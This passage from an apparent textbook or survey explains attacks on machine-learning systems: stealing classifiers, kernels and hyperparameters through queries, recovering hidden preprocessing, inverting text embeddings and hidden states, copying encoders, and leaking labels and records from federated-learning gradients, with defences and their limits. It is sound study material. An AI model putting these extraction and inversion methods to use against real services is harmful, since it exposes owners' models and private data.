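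The Lowd and Meek attack works only with two classes. With more, a linear classifier picks the class with the largest sum wᵢ·x + bᵢ, and each pair of neighbouring classes has its own piece of boundary. Retraining still works on these multi-class models. Tramèr and colleagues used 100 queries per parameter, or 26,000 on average, and got copies that agreed with their targets on more than 99.9% of inputs. Equation solving had done as well with a hundredth of the queries. The retrained copies matched their targets more often on real records than on random inputs, probably because most real records lie far from any boundary.

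Researchers in active learning had worked on much the same problem in order to reduce human labelling, by letting the learning algorithm choose which examples people should label. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that such an algorithm becomes an extraction attack if the target model replaces the human labeller. The best match is query synthesis, in which the algorithm makes up its own examples. People may find these hard to judge, but a prediction service will label anything in the right format.

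With one feature, locating the boundary to one part in 2,000 takes on the order of 2,000 labels if the points are random, but only 11 if each point is chosen to halve the remaining interval.

For models with many features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used an algorithm that tracks all the weight vectors consistent with the answers so far. At each step it constructs an input whose label will shrink this set quickly, whichever label comes back. They set the unknown scale by giving every weight vector a length of one. On a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features, the attack came within 0.0001 of the true vector after 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. They report that their attacks did better than Lowd and Meek's.

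### Returning wrong labels

An owner who has already withheld the scores can also falsify some of the labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues first considered a server that flips each label at random with a fixed probability. An attacker can send the same input many times and take the majority answer, or use one of several algorithms designed for unreliable labels. When the server flipped 40% of its answers, which would also have given honest customers four wrong answers out of ten, extracting the digit classifier took 36,546 queries instead of 900 and cost $3.65.

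A better defence concentrates the errors near the decision boundary, where attackers send their queries. In a scheme by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the owner trains a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one for each query. The classifiers agree on inputs far from the boundary, so honest users notice little. They disagree close to the boundary, so repeating a query there no longer reliably gives the right label. The query synthesis algorithms that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried all failed against this scheme.

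But an attack that doesn't look for the boundary still worked. It is similar to a simple method that labels random inputs, multiplies each one by its label (+1 or −1), and averages the results. If the inputs are spread evenly around the origin, the average points roughly in the direction of w, and errors near the boundary have little effect on it. The scheme therefore takes away the attacker's most efficient methods but leaves her a slower one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suspect that a defence can't do more without giving up some accuracy.

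### Curved boundaries

A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel is still linear, but in a longer list of features. With two features, the kernel (xᵢ·x + 1)² multiplies out into squares, products and single features, so the score has the form

w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + w₃x₁x₂ + w₄x₁ + w₅x₂ + b.

This is a weighted sum of five quantities that the attacker can compute from x₁ and x₂. It has six unknowns, but one only sets the scale, so five suitable points on the curve determine the rest. Each point takes 11 queries to find, so the five points take 55 queries.

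Tramèr and colleagues note that the Lowd and Meek attack carries over to polynomial kernels in this way. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot set the new features independently. No email has x₁ = 0 and x₁² = 4, so she can't vary x₁² and hold everything else fixed. She can instead search along straight lines in the original features and put the crossings into the formula above.

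The list of features soon becomes too long, however. With 100 original features, a polynomial of degree 2 has 5,151 coefficients and one of degree 3 has 176,851, and each coefficient requires its own point on the boundary. For the more common radial basis function kernel, the list is infinite, so there is no finite set of equations to solve.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore used retraining to extract machines with radial basis function kernels. The attacker also has to find the kernel's constant γ, which sets how fast similarity falls off with distance. Owners usually choose it from a standard range, so she can train one copy for each plausible value and keep the copy that best predicts answers she has set aside. All the copies can use the same answers, so this takes no extra queries.

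Adaptive retraining again worked best. Machines with curved boundaries were harder to copy than linear ones, but at the largest query limits, which averaged 2,050 queries, the copies agreed with their targets on over 99% of inputs. Linear models needed about two and a half times fewer queries to reach the same agreement. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later improved the method by making one query per round. They generate random inputs, score each with the current copy, and query only the input whose score is closest to zero. They report that this is 5 to 224 times more efficient, although they assumed that the attacker already knew the kernel's settings.

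An attacker doesn't have to train the same kind of model as the target. *Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a neural network trained to imitate a support vector machine. The copy reproduces the support vector machine's behaviour but does not reveal its kernel or support vectors.

### Recovering the kernel and the subspace

In *Deconstructing Kernel Machines*, Ali, Rushdi and Ho (2014) tried to work out the internals of a support vector machine using only the labels it returns. They located points on the boundary by what they call bracketing, trapping each point between inputs with different labels to whatever accuracy is needed. For a machine with d features and m support vectors, they showed that a number of queries proportional to dm is enough to determine which of five common kernels the machine uses and which subspace its support vectors span.

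The method requires more features (d) than support vectors (m). With a polynomial kernel, the score depends on an input only through its dot products with the support vectors. If d is greater than m, some directions are at right angles to all the support vectors, and moving the input in those directions doesn't affect the score. The score therefore varies only within a subspace of at most m dimensions. An attacker can find this subspace by measuring the tilt of the boundary at different points. Each measurement takes about d crossings, and about m measurements cover the subspace, which fits the total of dm. (With a radial basis function kernel, the score also depends on the length of the input, so the argument needs a small correction.) The attack on the last layer of a language model relied on a similar fact, that the logits occupy only part of the space available to them.

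The spam filter doesn't meet the condition. It has two features, and its two support vectors already span the whole plane, so an attacker would learn nothing from finding the subspace. Even if only 3% of training records become support vectors, the low figure that Cortes and Vapnik reported, a machine trained on 10,000 records has 300 support vectors and would need more than 300 features to meet the condition. Text classifiers that count thousands of different words can meet it, but a credit model with 20 features probably can't.

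For polynomial kernels, Ali and colleagues could then reconstruct the entire boundary with a number of further queries proportional to m³. They obtained a set of "quasi-support vectors", which can replace the real support vectors when computing labels. The subspace alone does not identify the real ones, since many sets of vectors span it.

### Encrypted queries

Secure multi-party computation lets a customer and a model's owner compute an answer together without the customer revealing her inputs or the owner revealing his model. One way to do this is homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The customer encrypts her input, the server computes an encrypted result without being able to read either, and the customer decrypts the result.

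Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019), in *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, attacked a protocol of this kind designed for indoor localisation. It uses support vector regression, which computes the same kind of sum as a support vector machine but returns the sum itself instead of its sign. They estimated that an attacker could extract a highly accurate model with 854 queries in seven minutes over the internet, and that this many predictions would cost nine cents on Amazon's platform.

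The encryption does not prevent the attack, because the customer has to be able to read the answer. If the spam filter returned its score under such a protocol, she would encrypt (1, 0), decrypt the reply and read 2.5, just as she would without encryption. TU Darmstadt's *Silently Learning your Support Vector Machines Models*, the description of the thesis project behind the paper, calls such attacks "attacks on the 'ideal functionality'". The ideal functionality is what even a perfect protocol would reveal, which here is the answer. The attacker follows the protocol throughout and only chooses her inputs carefully.

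Regression is more exposed than classification. Equation solving recovers a regression model exactly with a linear kernel, and also with a polynomial kernel, using one query for each coefficient of the expanded formula. A classifier's owner can limit the leak by returning only labels, but a localisation service has to return the position to be useful.

Secure computation may make model theft harder to notice, because a server that cannot read its queries cannot check them for suspicious patterns, such as a series of inputs that get steadily closer to the decision boundary. The server can still count queries and limit how many each customer sends, but if the limit is in the hundreds, ordinary customers might reach it before it delays a thief much.

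### Recovering the penalty constant

The owner of a support vector machine has to choose the penalty constant C before training. Finding a good value usually means training the machine many times with different values and testing each version on held-out records. This search can take far more computation than the final training run, and someone who steals C can skip it.

*Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows the training records and the learning algorithm. An ordinary customer of a training service fits this description. She uploads her own records, and the service picks the hyperparameters by a secret method. She could upload a small sample, let the service tune the hyperparameters on it, recover the chosen value, and then pay only for a single training run on the full data. In simulations and on Amazon's service, this saved a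 good deal of money without making the model worse.

For a linear support vector machine, the training objective adds up the violations of the strip and a penalty λ|w|², where λ = 1/(2C). Setting its slope to zero gives

2λw = Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the records that violate the strip. (Records exactly on its edge need separate treatment, because the slope is undefined there.)

Suppose the owner trained the spam filter on many emails, and two of them ended up inside the strip, a spam message at (0.5, 1) and a legitimate one at (0.1, 1.2). No email lies exactly on the edge. Subtracting the legitimate email from the spam gives (0.4, −0.2), and the weights are (2, −1). The first feature gives 4λ = 0.4 and the second gives −2λ = −0.2. Both yield λ = 0.1, so C is 5. Real models have many more equations than unknowns, and no single value satisfies them all exactly, so Wang and Gong estimate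 λ by least squares. For kernel machines, they write the same condition in terms of the coefficients of the training records.

Someone who has a kernel machine's file may be able to read C from it without solving any equations. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that every record that violates the margin has a coefficient of exactly C, and that no coefficient can be larger. If there is at least one such record, C is therefore the largest coefficient in the file.

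Wang and Gong's attack recovers λ exactly if training reaches the exact minimum, and if training stops slightly short, the error grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum. They tested values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 and obtained accurate estimates for all the algorithms they studied, including linear and kernel support vector machines and small neural networks. *Inference Attacks* describes the attack as limited to simple algorithms like these. Large networks are probably a poor target because their training seldom reaches a minimum.

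An attacker who lacks the parameters can extract them first. Wang and Gong did this by solving equations, and their estimates remained accurate. A copy made from labels alone is less useful here, because without the scale of w the attacker can't tell which records lie inside the strip. She would have to train a machine with each of several values of C and see which one reproduces the target's labels.

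Wang and Gong also tested rounding the parameters as a defence. This made the estimates worse, by an amount that depended on the algorithm. For LASSO, a form of linear regression, the error stayed at around a thousandth or less even when the parameters were rounded to one decimal place. Among support vector machines, rounding protected the standard version less than a variant that squares the violations before adding them up.

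## Feature extraction: hidden preprocessing, embeddings and encoders

So far, the spam filter's customer could send features such as (0, 1) directly to the classifier. A real mail service would take the raw email and compute the features in its own code. If ex is the feature extractor and f the classifier, the service returns f(ex(M)) for a raw input M. The customer knows M but not ex(M), so she can't write down equations for f until she has worked out what ex does.

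In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues extracted a model from Amazon's service even though its preprocessing was hidden. A survey by Papernot and colleagues from the same year listed no method for doing this.

### Scaling and bins

Some preprocessing does not hinder extraction. Suppose the filter divides the number of links by 10 and gives the result a weight of 20. Since 20 · (x₁/10) = 2x₁, a customer who fits her formula to the raw number finds a weight of 2, and her copy behaves exactly like the original. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this works for any model that starts with a weighted sum, including logistic regressions, linear support vector machines and ordinary neural networks. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel instead measures distances between inputs. If the owner scaled each feature differently, no single value of γ can compensate, and the customer has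 to estimate the scales too.

Amazon's default preprocessing was harder to ignore. It sorted each numeric feature into bins and replaced the number with a list of yes-or-no features, one per bin, of which exactly one is "yes". The classifier then learned a separate weight for each bin. Say the spam filter does this with the years of acquaintance, with bin edges at 0.5, 2 and 6 years and a bias of 0.5:

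| Years of acquaintance | Weight of the bin | Score if the query gives only the years |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 to 6 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| over 6 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

As the customer raises the number of years from zero, the score stays at 1.5 until it drops to 0.7 at a bin edge. She can find the edge by halving intervals, as in the search for a decision boundary. In a range of ten years, she needs about 14 queries to locate one edge to within 0.001 years. Once she has all the edges, she can do the binning on her own computer.

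The attacker still needs the weights. A complete email switches on one bin for every feature, so each score mixes several unknowns. Amazon's service made these easier to separate by setting all of a feature's bins to zero when a query left that feature out. An empty query returned the bias alone, and a query with only the years returned the bias plus one weight.

Amazon didn't document how its service treated missing features, so Tramèr and colleagues guessed, ran the extraction and checked whether the copy matched. Their largest test was on a model they had trained in their own account on Adult, a data set of census records. Amazon turned each possible value of the data set's categorical features, such as occupation, into a separate yes-or-no feature. The attack took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and it cost $0.15. The copy agreed with the target on every input they tried.

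The bin edges also show how a feature's values were distributed in the training data, because Amazon placed them so that each bin held the same number of training records. In the example, the customer learns that a quarter of the training emails came from senders whom the recipient had known for less than half a year, and half from senders known for less than two years. For a bank's model, the same search would show how its customers' incomes or debts are distributed. The edges don't identify anybody in a large data set, but in a very small one an edge would lie close to the values of particular records.

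If the service returns only labels, the Lowd and Meek attack fails against categories because they have no interval to halve. But adaptive retraining worked about as well on models that use categories as it did when the attacker could set the features directly. Tramèr and colleagues did not test text features such as word counts, but they expected these to be easy to reverse-engineer too.

### Resizing and cropping

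Image classifiers usually accept only one size of image, so a service first shrinks or crops whatever a user uploads. An outsider who receives only a label can't look for jumps in a score, but Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) still recovered the preprocessing by guessing it and checking the guess (*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*).

The attacker first looks for two images that get different labels even though they differ in only one pixel, by the smallest possible step of 1/255. Finding this pair takes about 40 queries, again using binary search. Both images lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change is likely to flip one of the labels.

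The attacker then guesses how the service preprocesses images, for example that it keeps only the central 224 × 224 pixels of a 256 × 256 image. She changes the border of both images and sends them again. If the guess is right, the classifier never sees the border, so the labels can't change. If the service does use some of those pixels, at least one label will probably change. Both labels could still stay the same by chance, so she repeats the test with different border changes until the chance of a mistake is below 1%.

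The crop size is especially easy for an attacker to find. She guesses a size and changes only the pixels outside that crop. If her guess is too large, the service discards all the changed pixels and the labels stay the same. If it is too small, the service uses some of them and the labels can change. She can therefore learn whether to guess smaller or larger, and halve the range of possible sizes each time. For resizing, she has to try the candidates one by one.

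Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on image classifiers hosted by the platform Hugging Face, where they could look up the true settings afterwards.

| Preprocessing to identify | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Centre crop of any size | 52 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 to 100 | 70 |
| Resizing to one of seven common sizes | 49 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

If a service applies several preprocessing steps in a row, the attacker can treat the later ones as part of the classifier and recover the steps one at a time. The method only finds steps that are on the attacker's list of candidates, so an owner who invents an unusual step is safer than one who, like most, uses the defaults of a popular software library.

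The attacker learned the preprocessing in order to fool the classifier. Attacks that search for misclassified images using only the predicted labels were up to seven times less effective when a preprocessor was applied before the model, and recovering the preprocessor restored most of the lost effectiveness. Secret preprocessing also slows attackers in other settings. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that attacks prepared on a released file classifier succeeded much less often against a version that read different bytes of each file, but nearly all succeeded once the attacker made larger changes.

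### Turning an embedding back into text

Learned features usually come from a network called an encoder, which turns a text or an image into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Inputs with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. A small classifier, often a linear one, then takes the embedding as input. Search systems also store embeddings in large databases and answer a question by finding the nearest vectors. Some companies rent such a database from an outside service and send it the embeddings but not the texts.

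Whether this protects the texts depends on how much of them an embedding retains. The spam filter's two numbers retain almost nothing of an email, since many emails have one link per hundred words and come from someone who has been a contact for a year. But an embedding of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 12,288 bits, far more than the information in a passage of 32 tokens, which is at most about 480 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

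An attacker can recover a text from its embedding in two ways. She can embed many texts of her own and train a decoder, a network that predicts the text from the vector. Or she can embed one guess after another and keep those whose vectors are closest to the target, usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A decoder alone tends to recover the topic but not the exact wording, and a blind search through all possible texts is infeasible.

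Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, combined the two. Their decoder first guesses the text. They embed the guess, and a second network writes a corrected text from the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. They repeat this up to 50 times and follow several promising versions at once. For a sentence about a German glass painter, the first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and town, with a similarity of 0.85. The fourth guess matched the original exactly, including the punctuation.

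| Encoder | Average length in tokens | Recovered exactly | Word overlap (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 32 | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 81 | 8.0% | 84 |

Thirty-two tokens are about 25 words. Exact recovery falls steeply with length, but most of the words are still recovered at 81 tokens. On passages of about 128 tokens from other collections, the overlap was 52 to 65. Morris and colleagues did not test longer texts, although many databases embed whole pages.

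Morris and colleagues also tested the method on hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens, into which other researchers had inserted invented patient names. It recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the notes word for word. They had trained it on Wikipedia, so an attacker doesn't need samples of the target documents, but does need access to the encoder to embed intermediate guesses. When they withheld those embeddings, the share of exact recoveries after 50 rounds of simple correction fell from 52% to 4%.

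That access is often easy to get, since many companies use the same few encoders. Embedding five million training passages through OpenAI's service would have cost about $35 at 2023 prices.

### Embeddings from an unknown encoder

A thief who copies a database of embeddings may not know which encoder produced them. Two encoders give the same sentence completely different coordinates, so a decoder trained for one is useless on the other. She could learn to translate between the two encoders if she had the same texts embedded by both, but she normally doesn't have such pairs.

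Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate embeddings from one encoder's space to another's without paired embeddings of the same texts. The method relies on the idea that good encoders place similar texts close together, even though the coordinates differ between encoders. For example, an invoice and a receipt lie close together in both spaces, and a lunch order lies further away. With enough texts, the two sets of points have similar shapes, and one can look for a mapping that aligns them.

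The system, vec2vec, learns networks that translate vectors from the unknown space to a known one and back. During training, another network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that this network classifies as real. Vectors must also return to their starting points after a round trip, and vectors that were similar before translation must remain similar afterwards. Each of these conditions was necessary. Without the last one, for example, the translations matched the right texts no better than chance.

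For most pairs of encoders, over 90% of translated embeddings were closer to the correct text's embedding than to any of 8,191 others. These texts came from the same Wikipedia-based collection as the training data. The share of correct matches was almost as high for tweets but much lower for medical records, where it ranged from 1% to 60% when the two encoders came from different model families.

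Once the vectors are in a known space, the thief can run an existing inversion method on them. Jha and colleagues did this with 50 internal emails from the energy company Enron and report that, for some pairs of encoders, the output revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails. But a language model judged whether each reconstruction revealed anything, which is a much lower standard than recovering the text. For example, an email saying that an expense report was ready for approval came back as a vague line about an upcoming expense statement. The thief therefore learns what many of the emails are about and sometimes a name. With access to the encoder, she could have read short emails nearly word for word.

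The method also needs a lot of data. With 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder, the translator matched 81% of texts correctly, but with 10,000 it matched only 1%. A large company's document store would be big enough, but a small firm's probably wouldn't. Training is also unstable, and Jha and colleagues picked the best of several runs. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns the spaces with linear transformations instead of vec2vec's deeper networks.

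### Hidden states that determine the prompt

The experiments on embeddings measure how much text an attacker can recover in practice. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a language model's hidden states almost always contain enough information to identify the prompt. The model computes a hidden state at each position of the prompt, and two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last position.

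To see why, suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its hidden state is θ for prompt A and θ² for prompt B. The two states are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, and the chance of drawing exactly either value at random from a continuous range is zero. In a real model, the difference between two prompts' hidden states is also a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is zero either for all weights or only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the difference isn't zero. They then show that gradient descent cannot move the random starting weights into the set with no volume. They found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six language models.

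The proof assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and exact arithmetic, whereas many companies round their models' weights and hidden states to save memory. It covers language models that read from left to right, but not image encoders. Two different hidden states may also be too close together to tell apart after rounding or noise, although the smallest gaps in the tests were far above the threshold for a collision.

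Even if only one prompt fits, the attacker still has to find it. The paper's recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the attacker tries each token in the vocabulary until one produces the observed state. She keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, she needs at most five million trials, compared with up to 50,000¹⁰⁰ if she had to guess the whole prompt at once. She can't search token by token if she has only the last position's state, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave that case to future work.

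*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies another way to recover the prompt from the hidden states at all positions, using gradients to guide the search. It also treats efficient computation as the main difficulty. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to next-token probabilities. If the extension holds, a complete and exact set of these probabilities would also determine the prompt.

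### Features sent from a device to a server

A phone may be too slow to run a large network, and its owner may not want to upload raw photographs or messages. In split inference, the phone runs the first few layers and sends only the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest.

Encrypting the connection prevents eavesdroppers from reading the features, but the server has to read them to continue the computation. The server usually belongs to the company that made the model, so its operator also knows the phone's half of the model. That puts the operator in a better position than Morris and colleagues were with OpenAI's encoder, which they could query but not inspect.

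With a language model, the later layers use the hidden states at all earlier positions of the prompt, so the phone has to send the operator all of them, which is what SIPIT requires. Nikolaou and colleagues name shared inference as a natural setting for SIPIT, along with leaked caches, the stored intermediate results that let a server continue a text without reprocessing it. They did not attack a deployed system of either kind.

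Moving the split to a later layer requires more computation on the phone, and the features there may retain just as much about the input. The proof applies at any depth, and in the small version of GPT-2, the hidden states of different prompts moved further apart in later layers. Image networks may lose more detail with depth, but Morris and colleagues cite earlier researchers who trained decoders to recover images, with some loss, from a classifier's final logits.

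Splitting does help with the spam filter. If the phone computes the links per hundred words and the years of acquaintance and sends only those, the server can't reconstruct the email, because the features contain so little information. A filter that used a 768-number embedding would be more accurate but would lose that protection.

### Copying an encoder

Encoders are expensive to train, and some companies sell access to theirs by returning the embedding of whatever a customer sends. The customer can train a copy on these answers. She collects inputs x₁, x₂, …, records the embeddings h(xᵢ), and adjusts her own network g to make

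Σ |g(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)|²

as small as possible. Each answer contains hundreds of numbers, where a classifier's answer may be a single label, so she learns much more per query. For an encoder that only multiplied its input by a matrix, one query per input feature would reveal the entire matrix.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) copied image encoders in a similar way in *StolenEncoder*, including a paid one from Clarifai. Classifiers built on the copies were about as accurate as those built on the originals, and copying took far less data and computation than training from scratch. Dziedzic and colleagues also found in 2022 that training a copy directly on the returned vectors takes few queries. For text, Morris and colleagues cite a later paper by Dziedzic and colleagues, which found that sentence encoders are easy to copy and that copying is hard to prevent.

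An encoder's owner can't withhold the embedding, because customers pay for it. A copied encoder could also help an attacker invert embeddings. Morris and colleagues suggest that she could embed her intermediate guesses with the copy, which would save queries to the real encoder.

### Recognising a public encoder

Many owners download a public encoder instead of training their own. They then train a small classifier on its embeddings or fine-tune the whole network, adjusting it slightly to their task. An outsider who identifies the public model already has most of the target.

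If the owner added a linear support vector machine or a logistic regression to an unchanged public encoder h, the target computes w·h(x) + b. With an embedding of 768 numbers, the only secrets are 768 weights and a bias. A customer who receives the sum can send 769 inputs to the service, embed the same inputs herself and solve for w and b, as long as the embeddings are independent. If she receives only labels, she can train a linear classifier on the embeddings and the labels. In both cases she avoids extracting a deep network.

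The attacker can again guess and check to identify the encoder. For each candidate, she takes an ordinary image and computes a second one that looks different but has almost the same embedding. If the target uses that encoder, it should give both images the same label. If a wrong guess produced random labels among ten classes, five pairs would all agree by chance only once in 100,000 attempts. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) used probes of this kind and could identify the public model from labels alone with few queries. The test works only for models on the attacker's list, and heavy fine-tuning would make it less reliable because the owner's encoder would no longer give the two images nearly the same embedding.

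### Noise, compression and access

An owner can add random noise to each embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues measured how this noise affects search quality and their own attack, on passages of up to 32 tokens. The search score is an average over a set of standard retrieval tests, and a higher score means better search. The text score measures how many word sequences the reconstruction shares with the original, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

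| Noise per coordinate | Search score (out of 1) | Reconstructed text score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search gets 2% worse and the reconstruction loses almost 90% of its score. At 0.1, search stops working. The useful range is narrow because noise adds up across the coordinates. For a vector of length 1 with 768 coordinates, noise of 0.01 per coordinate has a total length of about 0.28, while noise of 0.1 has a total length of about 2.8, almost three times that of the embedding itself.

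The favourable trade-off at 0.01 was measured against an attack trained only on clean embeddings. An attacker who knows about the noise can add the same amount to her own training data, and Morris and colleagues did not test how much text this would recover. They also warn that even when the reconstruction is garbled, an attacker might still infer something cruder, such as which illness a note is about. Noise helps even less against someone copying the encoder, who can average it out much as she would with noisy scores. *StolenEncoder* tested three defences that alter the returned vectors and found them insufficient.

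Compressing embeddings saves storage but may not remove the details an attacker needs. Even if the owner kept only one bit of each of the 768 numbers, the vector could hold 768 bits, more than the 480 in a 32-token passage. Its size therefore doesn't rule out recovering the passage, though recovery may still be impossible. A 128-token text can contain up to 1,920 bits, more than this one-bit vector can hold. Such rounding also makes the distances that search depends on less accurate, so the owner has to measure the loss on her own data.

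Restricting access to the encoder does not reduce accuracy. An attacker who can neither query the encoder nor copy it can't check her guesses. She can only try to translate between embedding spaces, which takes tens of thousands of vectors and mostly reveals topics and scattered details. The owner has to train or fine-tune a private encoder for this defense, since anyone can query a popular one.

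An option that takes less computation is to multiply every embedding by the same secret rotation matrix R. Rotations preserve all dot products, so search results stay the same, but a decoder trained for the original encoder fails. However, if an attacker learns the texts behind 768 of the stored vectors, perhaps because she submitted those documents herself, she can embed them with the public encoder and solve linear equations for R. Even without any known texts, she may still be able to exploit the shape of the embedding space, which rotation preserves and which Jha and colleagues used to translate between encoders.

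Morris and colleagues conclude that owners should protect embeddings as they would the text itself. A company that rents its database from an outside service therefore has to either trust the service with its documents or encrypt the vectors and find a way to search them while encrypted.

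## Labelling: leaked training labels and copying a model from its answers

The spam filter learned from labels that recipients supplied when they marked old emails as spam or legitimate. Labels are often the most expensive and most private part of a training set. A hospital can't train a tumour detector on its scans until doctors have marked the tumours, and those marks record patients' diagnoses. When several parties train a model together, an outsider may be able to recover the labels from the updates they exchange. She may instead send her own unlabelled data to a finished model and use its answers as labels.

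### Labels in training updates

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without sending their records to each other or to a central server. Each hospital computes a gradient on its own records. The gradient lists how fast the model's error would grow if each parameter increased slightly. The hospital sends this gradient to a server, which combines the gradients from all the hospitals and returns an improved model.

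Classifiers usually measure error by cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true class. The gradient at logit i is then

pᵢ − yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the second class is the true one:

(0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1).

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so for every record only the true class has a negative entry, however good the model is.

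Hospitals share gradients for the weights, and not for the logits. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that the sign usually survives this step. The gradient for the weights leading to logit i is the logit's gradient multiplied by a, the vector of outputs from the layer before. If a is (2, 0, 1), the three rows of the last layer's gradient are

(1.4, 0, 0.7), (−1.6, 0, −0.8) and (0.2, 0, 0.1).

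ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the row with negative entries belongs to the true class. With other activation functions, a may contain negative numbers, but the true class's row still points in the opposite direction from all the others.

Zhao and his co-authors tested the rule 1,000 times each on handwritten digits, photographs from 100 classes, and the faces of 5,749 people. It found the right label every time, as the derivation implies. An earlier method by Zhu and colleagues, which searched for the label and the image together, was right in 89.9%, 83.3% and 79.1% of runs. But the rule needs a separate gradient for each record, and hospitals normally send one gradient for a whole batch.

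### From the gradient to the record

With a very small model, the gradient of one record reveals the features as well as the label. Suppose the spam filter is a logistic regression, and a recipient marks the email with features (1, 4) as spam. The filter had assigned it a spam probability of 0.18, so the bias gradient is 0.18 − 1 = −0.82. The two weight gradients are that number times the features, about −0.82 and −3.27. Anyone who sees the update can recover (1, 4) by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient.

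Recovering a record from the gradient of a linear support vector machine does not require the division. A record that violates the empty strip adds −yx to the weight gradient and −y to the bias gradient. The spam message at (0.5, 1), which has y = +1, would add (−0.5, −1) and −1, which are the record and its label with their signs reversed. Other records add nothing.

Deep networks have no such shortcut for the whole input, but an attacker can search for it. Zhu and colleagues (2019) introduced the method, gradient matching, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker starts with an image of random noise, x′, and a guessed label, and computes the gradient they would have produced. Every participant has the current weights W, so she can do this on her own computer. She then adjusts x′ to shrink the difference

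|∇W′ − ∇W|²,

where ∇W is the gradient the hospital shared and ∇W′ is hers. If the two gradients match, her image is probably close to the original. Knowing the label makes the search easier. In an example with a photograph of a face, iDLG needed 90 rounds of adjustment to reach the quality that Zhu and colleagues' method reached in 200. All of iDLG's tests used a small network with random weights and images of at most 32 × 32 pixels.

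### Batches and secure aggregation

When a hospital adds up the gradients of several records, the sign rule becomes unreliable. Suppose the batch has two records, both with the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and their true classes are the second and the first. The sum is

(0.7, −0.8, 0.1) + (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.4, −0.6, 0.2).

The first class is in the batch, but its gradient entry is positive. An attacker who can estimate the probabilities can still count the labels. Here the probabilities add up to (1.4, 0.4, 0.2), and subtracting the gradient leaves (1, 1, 0), which means the batch has one record from each of the first two classes. Her estimate will often be good early in training, because an untrained model gives nearly the same probabilities to every input. She learns how many patients have each diagnosis, but not which patients.

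Batches also make the images harder to recover. A gradient with a million entries gives the attacker a million equations, while 400 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels contain about 1.2 million unknown values. The count is only a rough guide, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and an attacker can search only realistic images. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) reproduces images recovered from a batch. Their order has changed and some pixels are wrong, but they closely resemble the originals. The survey also describes a later attack that made the search more stable by comparing only the directions of the two gradients.

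Secure aggregation hides each hospital's gradient from the server. Each pair of hospitals agrees on secret random numbers, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel when the server sums the gradients, so it learns only the total. In effect, 50 hospitals with 20 records each become one batch of 1,000. The server can still estimate the label counts for the whole group, and if 49 of the hospitals colluded with it, they could subtract their own gradients from the total to recover the fiftieth hospital's gradient.

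Du and colleagues (2025) tested gradient inversion under realistic conditions in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* and concluded that the threat is limited. Participants in real systems often take several training steps before they share anything, and the attacker has to reconstruct those steps too. Simple processing of the gradients also defeated the attacks. But an attacker can read a label from the gradient of a single record without any search, so these difficulties don't protect the labels of a participant who shares such gradients.

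### When parties hold different columns

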